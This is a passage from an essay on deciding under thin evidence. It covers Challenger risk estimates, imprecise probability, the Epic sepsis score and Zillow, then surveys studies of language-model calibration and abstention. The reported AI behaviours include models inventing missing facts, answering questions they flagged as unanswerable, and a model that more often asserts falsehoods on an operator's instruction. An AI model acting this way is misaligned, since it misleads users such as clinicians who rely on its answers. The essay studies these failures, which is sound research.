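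Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the risk using only data available before the launch. They had 138 joint records, six from each flight, and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the chance that heat would erode a joint's main O-ring. At 31°F, their average estimate of this chance was 88%, with a 90% range from 50% to 100%. Erosion alone doesn't destroy a shuttle, because each joint has a second O-ring. Allowing for the further steps that lead to disaster, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more at 60°F.

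Their range for erosion assumed that the logistic curve was right. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, tried six curves, gave them equal weight at first, and then reweighted them by how well they explained the 138 records:

| Curve | Average estimate of erosion at 31°F | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log (S-shaped) | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 90% | 29% |
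| Probit (S-shaped) | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic, with leak-test pressure added | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared added | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

The first five curves almost coincide between 53 and 81°F and diverge only at low temperatures, so the flights could do little to distinguish them. The weighted average is still 88%, but the 90% range widens to 33–100%. Draper calculated that all of this evidence provided about as much information as observing a single joint at 31°F.

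Nearly the same range follows without fitting a curve. On the 53°F flight, two of the six joints (33%) had eroded. If cold can only increase erosion, as engineers expected of rubber, the best estimate for 31°F must be between 33% and 100%. Draper reports that Lavine found these limits in 1991 from little more than this assumption.

People who would always give a number can argue that this case supports them. The estimate of 13% is 130 times the 1 in 1,000 threshold for a delay in the earlier example, so it could be badly wrong and still justify a delay. A rule against launching below 53°F would also have allowed a launch at 60°F, where the estimated risk was still at least 20 times the threshold. There is evidence about cases inside a validated domain, but it may show that the risk is too high.

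People who favor refusing can reply that the 13% depended on a curve nobody could check at 31°F, and that statisticians calculated it only after the accident, with hindsight. The rule against launching below 53°F needed no curve and would have kept the shuttle on the ground that morning. They can add that a single accident can't show whether 13% was accurate.

In practice, the two sides differ over what happens when there is no number. In its final recommendation, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" and advised launching. The managers treated the lack of proof as permission to launch, whereas a laboratory or a chemicals regulator treats it as a reason to test. A refusal protects people only if everyone has agreed beforehand on the safe thing to do without a number.

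Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, objected to using fitted curves of this kind outside the sampled temperatures, but they still wanted a figure. Their model combines the records with experts' judgment and gives several probabilities, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. The decision maker can then choose one of these or use a lower bound.

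### Equations beyond their data

Draper's problem, that several curves can fit the same data and then diverge, is common in science. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) studied it on 109 artificial problems about chemical reactions, populations, materials under stress and oscillators. They used language models to propose equations, then fitted these to the data. Each problem had 4,000 observations for fitting and calibration, and two sets of 500 test points, one inside the range of those observations and one beyond it.

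For the best single equation from an existing method, 90% intervals set by past errors contained the true value 89% of the time inside the range and only 63% of the time beyond it. As with the Vietnamese forecasts, a long record showed no sign of the drop beforehand. In a trial on separate problems, weighted conformal prediction, which corrects for a changed mix of cases, lowered coverage beyond the range from 61% to between 36% and 44%.

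Cham and colleagues had more success when they kept up to 24 equations for each problem and widened the range where these disagreed:

range = estimate ± q × s(x)

Here s(x) measures how far the equations' predictions at x are from the main estimate, and q is a multiplier set from past errors. If s(x) is typically 0.5 units at tested temperatures and 4 units at an untested one, and q is 2, the interval is ±1 at the tested temperatures and ±8 at the untested one. A fixed width would have been about ±1 at both. Scaling the width this way raised coverage outside the tested temperatures to 93% without changing the estimates.

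This result counts against both trusting the usual range and refusing outright, since an advisor could have given a useful range for most of these questions. But the method has no guarantee outside the tested range. Even when it was used, coverage fell short of 88% on 15 of the 109 problems, and coverage for an approach that didn't use language models rose only from 37% to 76%. The problems were also favorable, because each had an exact equation that a search might find or come close to. If all the equations in the set are wrong in the same way, they will agree and the range will be narrow.

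This happened in a forecast that Draper describes. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford used ten leading models to forecast oil prices. Under their main scenario, the models' disagreement implied a 90% range of $27 to $51 for 1986. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these. When Draper added the group's 11 other scenarios and ordinary forecasting error, $13 was still unlikely but no longer ruled out. He doubts there is a good way to reserve probability for scenarios nobody has listed.

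### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that some uncertainty can't be measured. He used the word "risk" only for cases where people can calculate a chance or estimate it from many similar cases. For example, some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but the share is so steady that the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Deciding whether to enter a new market has no such group of similar cases, and Knight called this "uncertainty".

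In a 1937 article, Keynes wrote of matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." An investor who asks about a company's revenue in ten years is in much the same position. However, Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they then behave as if they had calculated the odds. He distrusted this habit, but Bayesians use it to argue that every action implies a number.

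Imprecise probability is a middle course between giving a single number and giving none. Peter Walley developed the theory at length in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A Bayesian will say 50% for a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and also for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed if they have no idea which side the bend favors. On Walley's approach, someone might say about 50% for the first coin and 20% to 80% for the second, and the width of the range would show how little evidence there is.

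A range of probabilities also lets an advisor test precisely whether the evidence settles a decision. Under a common rule, one action beats another only if it does better at every probability in the range. With the shuttle's threshold of 1 in 1,000, a range from 5% to 40% settles the decision because all of it is above the threshold. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it includes the threshold, so the advisor should say that the evidence doesn't settle the decision and recommend a test or a safe default.

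Defenders of sharp probabilities reply that they can already tell the two coins apart. A Bayesian who starts by treating every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely will raise the probability of heads from 50% to 67% after one toss lands heads. For the coin already tossed 1,000 times, one more head barely changes the probability. On this view, the difference in evidence shows in how far the probability would shift, so the probability itself doesn't need to be a range.

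They also argue that ranges lead to bad choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga describes two bets on the same event, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Someone with a sharp probability p will always want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking when p is below 60% and the second when p is above 40%. But if someone's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, and the rule allows them to turn down both.

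Supporters of ranges can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair. Elga doubts that any such rule can work, and philosophers still disagree. Both camps can still agree that an advisor should report how much evidence it has, because even if its probabilities should be sharp, a user who hears only "50%" can't tell which coin it describes.

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that government analysts often publish exact predictions that depend on assumptions with little support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, given with no range, that the 2010 US health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. He calls it "wishful extrapolation" to assume without good reason that what held in one setting will hold in another.

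Manski's remedy is to start with what the data alone show and then add assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes. Suppose a builder has tested 80 of 100 components and four failed. The other 20 might all be sound or all be faulty, so the share of faulty components is between 4% and 24%. If the builder assumes that the untested components are like the tested ones, the estimate is 5%. That assumption may be reasonable if the builder chose the 80 at random, but not if the other 20 came from a different factory. Manski shares the objection to unsupported figures, but he would rather analysts published the wide range than nothing.

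### A sepsis score and a house-buying business

Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offers them a score meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the score before Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

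A sepsis score can be judged by how often it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would do so 50% of the time. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, but the result in Michigan was 63%. At the hospital's chosen cutoff, the score would have set off alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

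Michigan's patients were ordinary hospital patients, so a check on input ranges would probably not have flagged them. Epic's score had good results elsewhere but not at this hospital. A medical laboratory has to verify a manufacturer's reportable range on site before it uses a test, but no similar rule required hospitals to check Epic's score. The study covers only one health system, and part of the gap in performance may come from differences in how the researchers and Epic defined sepsis. It also didn't test whether patients would have done better without the score. In 2022 Epic released a new version and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

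Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and sell within months. It used software to help set its offers, so an error in a price forecast could cost it money directly. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, and it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

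Zillow had a long record of estimating what homes were worth, but buying them was a different task. It had to predict prices several months ahead in a market that the pandemic had made unusual, and it had to deal with sellers who knew their homes better than it did. Suppose 100 homes are worth $300,000 each, and the company's offers are 5% too high for half of them and 5% too low for the rest. The offers are right on average, but if owners accept only the high ones, the company buys 50 homes for $315,000 each and loses $750,000 before other costs. A record of accurate estimates would not have revealed this problem, because it would also include the homes whose owners would have refused to sell.

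Nobody outside the company can say how much this effect, the forecasts and the decision to buy so many homes so quickly each contributed to the loss. The losses also do not show that Zillow should have refused to estimate prices, since it could have bought fewer homes or made lower offers. Its rival Opendoor kept buying in 2021, then lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022 after the housing market weakened.

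## Can language models tell when a question exceeds their evidence?

All four positions require a warning when evidence is insufficient, because without one an advisor can't tell when to widen its range or decline. A chatbot takes questions about anything, so its developers often have little besides its output to use as a warning: the width of its ranges, the confidence it states, and whether it asks for more information. Test results differ by model and by what information is missing, and some are already out of date.

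### Ranges that usually miss

The most direct test of ranges is *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, an April 2026 study by researchers at the University of Zagreb. They asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, and to give a 95% range for each. The statistics came from four datasets, 100 from each, on personality, health in the US, health by country, and jobs and pay. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print.

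Coverage, the share of 95% ranges that contained the true value, was between 9% and 44%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. It should be about 95%. Larger models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had coverage of 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Nine of the models can reason at length before they answer, and the researchers varied how much these models reasoned. The table shows some of the results, with the median error given as a percentage of the true value. A reply is unusable if it lacks a valid estimate and range.

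| Model | Unusable replies, low effort | Unusable replies, high effort | Error, low effort | Error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 13% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 22% | 77% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 91% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.2, but across all nine models it had no consistent effect on accuracy. It widened the ranges, but not enough to raise coverage significantly. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, had a median error of 39%, about the same as GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

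An advisor can look more accurate just by skipping hard questions, so its error means little without its answer rate. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro seems to get worse as it reasons more because it answered every question at high effort, but at low effort it left out about a fifth of them, and those it answered tended to be easier.

In selective prediction, a model is also supposed to skip the hard questions, and most unusable replies in the study were refusals or requests for clarification. But a high rate of unusable replies doesn't prove good judgment. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the lowest error in the table because, at low effort, it usually reached its text limit before giving an answer. GPT-5-mini gave no usable reply to a third of the questions and was still far off on the rest.

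The models' knowledge varied by subject. When asked for percentages, they came closer to the truth than a fixed guess of 50% on 89% of personality questions but only 61% of questions from the US health survey. On that survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. For rare conditions, with true values below 20%, the models beat the fixed guess 97.5% of the time, but answering 18% to every question would also have beaten it. When the true value was above 50%, the models beat the fixed guess only 58% of the time.

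Web search made the estimates worse overall. In a small trial with 25 questions from each dataset, estimates with search were closer to the truth in only 40% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but that result rests on 32 comparisons and may be due to chance. The exact statistics weren't published, so the searches may have turned up figures for a slightly different group or year. Search might do much better on a question with a published answer.

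The researchers corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. For each model, effort level and dataset, they set aside 30% of the questions and used the errors on those to find a multiplier for the widths of the remaining ranges. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. But with only about 30 past questions, the multiplier for a 95% range depends on the worst estimate among them, so one terrible estimate can make every later range too wide to use.

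### A theory of the missing tails

An earlier paper, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), found a similar problem in smaller models. It introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer, given as a power of ten, is 10¹³. On average, the models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

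That is better than the 9% to 44% in the Zagreb study, but the difference doesn't mean that newer models have become worse. A range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ allows an error of a factor of ten in either direction, whereas an error of a few percentage points can put an estimate of a health statistic outside its range.

FermiEval's more surprising result is that asking for more confidence made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%.

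Epstein and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call a perception tunnel. Suppose that everything the model has learned implies some full distribution for the answer. Each time the model replies, it uses only one slice of that distribution, containing a share β of the probability, and treats the slice as the whole. The slice's position varies at random from one reply to the next. If the model gives a range for 1 − α of the slice, then

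actual coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β = 0.65, a 90% range has 58.5% coverage and a 99% range has 64%. Coverage cannot exceed β, whatever confidence level the user asks for, which roughly fits the results for GPT-4o-mini.

The theory also implies a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and combine the ranges. With β = 0.65, the slice can start anywhere from the bottom of the full distribution to its 35th percentile. A 90% range omits the lowest 5% of the slice, or 3.25 percentage points of the full distribution, so the range's lower end falls between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. When the lower ends from many replies are sorted in ascending order, the one 5% of the way up lies at the 5th percentile (3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5), where a calibrated 90% range should start. The upper ends work the same way, and the method doesn't require knowing β.

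This is still a hypothesis. It predicts that a model's ranges will shift noticeably when somebody repeats the question, so a model that gives the same narrow range every time would count against it. The remedy also assumes that the full distribution is sound. If a model's distribution for a health statistic is centered near 18% and the truth is 40%, asking a thousand times won't correct the error.

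Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o-mini represents more uncertainty than its output expresses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and Epstein and colleagues built ranges directly from these probabilities. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The wider ranges worsened the average interval score from 28 to 33 at the 90% level but improved it from 238 to 191 at the 99% level, where conformal prediction improved it further, to 109.

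### Confidence on hard and easy questions

A model can also state the probability that its answer is right. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of eleven models from 2025 and earlier with their accuracy. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam but underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

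The researchers devised a test called LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is correct to within a specified number of years. US life tables supply the true probability.

| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
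|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rises by 82 points, but the stated confidence rises by only 46. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it stays too close to the middle. This is a bad kind of error for an advisor because it inflates confidence most on the questions the advisor should decline.

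Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Michael and colleagues compared different models, and their chat group included some small and old ones. The Zagreb study mostly compared each model with itself at different levels of effort, so the two studies' results don't necessarily conflict.

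LifeEval is also an unusually favorable test. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from variation between people, and the life tables that describe it are public, so the models may have seen them in training. No table shows how far off a model's recall of a health statistic is likely to be. Good results on LifeEval are therefore better evidence that a model can describe variation between people than that it can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

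The researchers left out 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no way to score them. The Zagreb researchers counted requests for clarification as invalid. Both choices are reasonable for measuring calibration, but they exclude replies that an advisor should sometimes give.

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to make its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six freely downloadable models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 13 points. The researchers also showed the chatbots identical answers, sometimes presented as the chatbot's own and sometimes as the user's. The chatbots were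 on average 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Developers can therefore present a model's estimate to it as if the user had proposed it, which made confidence more accurate without retraining.

### Questions with no answer

In all of these tests, somebody could look up or calculate the answer, which isn't true of the nurse's question about a dose. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in June 2025, contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have unknown answers or false premises, and others are out of date, subjective, unclear or missing key facts. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. For example, a problem about a shopping bill might be cut to "How much did she pay?", with no prices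 given.

The study tested 20 models and measured how often they held back from a definite answer. Caveats and partial answers counted as holding back, so the test was fairly lenient. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details missing. Making a model larger barely helped. Meta's Llama 3.1 did about equally well with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and with 405 billion.

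Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in math and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. The reasoning models sometimes invented the missing facts. Their reasoning often contained doubts even when the final answer was definite, so a developer who reads only the final answer will miss some of the warnings.

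This comparison covered only two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Later studies also found that reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings. Asking them to reason first helped the smallest model slightly but made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reported that seven reasoning models still abstained less reliably than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though they could have stopped at the missing fact.

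The problem also appears in stronger models. In May 2026, Handler, Bedi and Shah took 500 medical exam questions and removed the correct option from each. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing so most often. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. The rate might be lower in open conversation, because a multiple-choice exam pushes a model to choose something, but hospital software with a required box for the dose would create similar pressure.

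### Detecting a gap without mentioning it

A model may fail to ask for a missing fact because it doesn't detect the gap or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these causes. They gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous in one test and simply answer it in the other.

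Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost never mentioned the problem when answering. Anthropic's models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their accuracy but made them ask for clarification even less often. That is a concern for any advisor that searches documents before it replies, because a page about acetaminophen makes the nurse's question look answerable even though it doesn't supply the weight.

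The word "knowing" in the title slightly overstates the result, because most of the models also flagged many clear questions. Suppose a model flags 70% of the 575 ambiguous questions and 50% of the 425 clear ones. It flags about 615 in all, and about 65% of those are ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of the whole set. Such a flag adds little information, and an advisor that acted on it would bother half of the people who asked clear questions. The test of behavior was also somewhat unfair, because the instructions told the models to answer directly. All ten models are also old now; the newest is GPT-4.1.

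False premises may be even harder to catch this way. In a July 2026 study by Wagner, also described in *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered*, models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better than chance when asked whether a question's premise was false. When Wagner instructed Llama 3.1 8B to check premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones, so a nurse with such an advisor would get objections to most of her ordinary questions too.

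### Signals inside the model

Wagner also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. It gave a higher score to a question with a false premise than to a sound one in roughly 69% to 77% of pairs, so the models' internal activity contained some information about the false premise that their answers didn't reflect. But the models' ordinary confidence in an answer was almost no help in predicting whether the question had a valid one.

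A model's internal confidence affects whether it declines to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-option factual questions. They first made each model choose an option and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, mostly when its earlier confidence had been low. Each 10-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

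To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over declining, and on 25 where it favored one only slightly. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first, which gave a pattern associated with high confidence.
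3. They added this pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

Gemma normally declined 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7% when pushed most strongly toward high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

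The models' confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they used it poorly when deciding whether to answer. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it declined more than half of them and was right on only 69% of the rest. Some of these refusals may have been unnecessary, because the researchers had warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. In about 90% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's measured confidence was higher for the right one. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers were each roughly normal with the same spread, answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest confidence, would have made it right about 94% of the time. A developer who can see these probabilities should therefore set a cutoff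 on them rather than leave the decision to the model.

Telling a model how sure it must be before answering doesn't work well either. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to answer only when its confidence was above a given threshold. Raising the threshold by 10 points improved accuracy by only about one point. The model was also far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma had the opposite problem and almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings of the instruction to find one that worked well. A developer who writes Chow's rule into a chatbot's instructions can't assume the chatbot will follow it.

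### Which findings still hold

Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced, and the newest models do much better on one kind of question, difficult factual ones. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks such questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later raised the top score to 33, and GPT-6 Astra then raised it to 44. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

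Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including those where the model declines to answer. The two measures together show how often a model declines. The table gives results for two of the models from the Zagreb study, using figures from DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and for two recent models. Some values are calculated from the others, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

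| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The comparison is approximate because the older pair took an earlier version of the test, and the current version omits questions that had become too easy. Even so, Gemini's improvement comes mostly from declining to answer. The newer model is right only slightly more often than the older one but wrong about one-ninth as often.

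Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score weights right and wrong answers equally, so under it a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If each wrong answer lost five points, Gemini would score about 36 and Claude about −42. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude would score higher. The hallucination rate alone can't show which model is better, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier list.

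Models' stated confidence has also become useful, at least on questions that have answers. In ConfidenceBench, a July 2026 test of 15 models on 200 private questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had an average Brier penalty of 0.103, compared with 0.1875 for calibrated random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did worse than that baseline, at 0.367.

Developers' own reports suggest that progress isn't steady. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview showed the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies when an operator tells it to assert something false. Such an advisor might detect that it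 lacks support for a price and still quote one because the company running it told it to.

The best models therefore no longer guess almost every time they don't know a fact. The finding about narrow ranges hasn't been tested in the same way. It covers models up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and AA-Omniscience doesn't ask for ranges. Every question in AA-Omniscience also has an answer, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ask the nurse for the patient's weight. On questions with missing information, the September 2026 results for reasoning models still agree with AbstentionBench.

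## How people respond to ranges, stated confidence and withheld answers

Suppose that an advisor does detect a gap in its evidence, and declines or gives an honest range. The person who asked still has to decide what to do. Researchers who study that decision measure three different things:

- Trust is how good people think the advisor is.
- Agreement is how often they follow its advice.
- Decision quality is how often they end up right, or how close they come.

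A warning can change how often users follow an advisor without improving their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an advisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and a user follows every answer. A warning that leads the user to reject 20 answers at random lowers agreement to 80%. About 14 of those 20 answers were right, so the user gains only by getting more than 14 of them right without help. If the warning instead leads the user to reject 20 wrong answers, agreement also falls to 80%, but the user can't end up with fewer right answers than before.

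### Clinicians and a withheld prediction

Researchers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by simulation. They collect a system's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, then calculate how well the two would do together if people handled every case the system declined. This assumes that hearing the system has declined doesn't change people's decisions.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used 45 cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause this condition, alone or together, so for each patient the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

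Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. About 10% of the withheld scores were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. Clinicians in the second group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not evidence for or against the patient having the condition.

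The table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was one of these mostly wrong ones.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad scores prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those scores. A simulation would have put the "no AI" figures in the last column, predicting 31 missed treatments for every 100 needed, when the real number was 42. A developer who used this simulation to decide when to hand cases over would overestimate the benefit, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

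The clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. Or the remaining scores on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Either would explain why they missed treatments but didn't give more unneeded ones. The message also gave no reason for the deferral. A nurse who reads "I can't give a dose without the patient's weight" is much less likely to misunderstand, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a message.

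The result is less firm than the table makes it look, for several reasons:

- The main outcome that the researchers had registered in advance was diagnosis, not treatment. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the bad scores shown and 62% with them withheld, so it recovered almost completely.
- The fall in right treatment decisions from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was.
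- Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.
- The clinicians were filling in an online survey and had no real patient in front of them.
- A real system doesn't know the right diagnoses and would withhold more good scores.

Experience with decision-support software may also help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the model deferred, compared with 13 points among the others. But the experienced group had only 78 members, who were older and more often physicians than the others, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

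These findings don't justify showing people bad predictions. Clinicians did worse with the scores withheld than with no AI at all, but they made fewer mistakes than when the scores were shown.

### Saying that the system declined, without its guess

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), had a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 198 people whether there was an animal in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI system had been too uncertain to decide. For a quarter of the photographs, people saw no message about the AI. For the rest, they saw a note that it had deferred, its uncertain guess, or both. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI's guesses were right half the time.

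People were right on 61.9% of the photographs when they saw only the deferral note and 58.4% when they saw no message. Across all conditions, seeing the AI's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The published averages imply about 59% accuracy when people saw both the note and the guess, so adding the guess cancelled most of the note's benefit.

A guess that is right half the time can hurt more than it helps. Seeing only the AI's guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and machine mistakes. People already agreed with the AI on most of the photographs it got right, so the guess changed few answers there. On photographs the AI got wrong, people were unsure too, and a wrong guess could sway them.

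The researchers suspect that the note helped because people took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and looked harder, but they did not measure how long people looked.

This is compatible with the result for clinicians, because the two experiments had different baselines. Bondi's participants knew throughout that an AI was involved and had practised with it, so 58.4% isn't what they would have scored alone. Telling people about a refusal could be better than not telling them and still leave them worse off than if they had never had the system. The clinicians also still saw the model's other scores for the same patient, whereas Bondi's participants had only one question to answer about each photograph. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would apply to other data and other kinds of user.

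### People who stop saying "I don't know"

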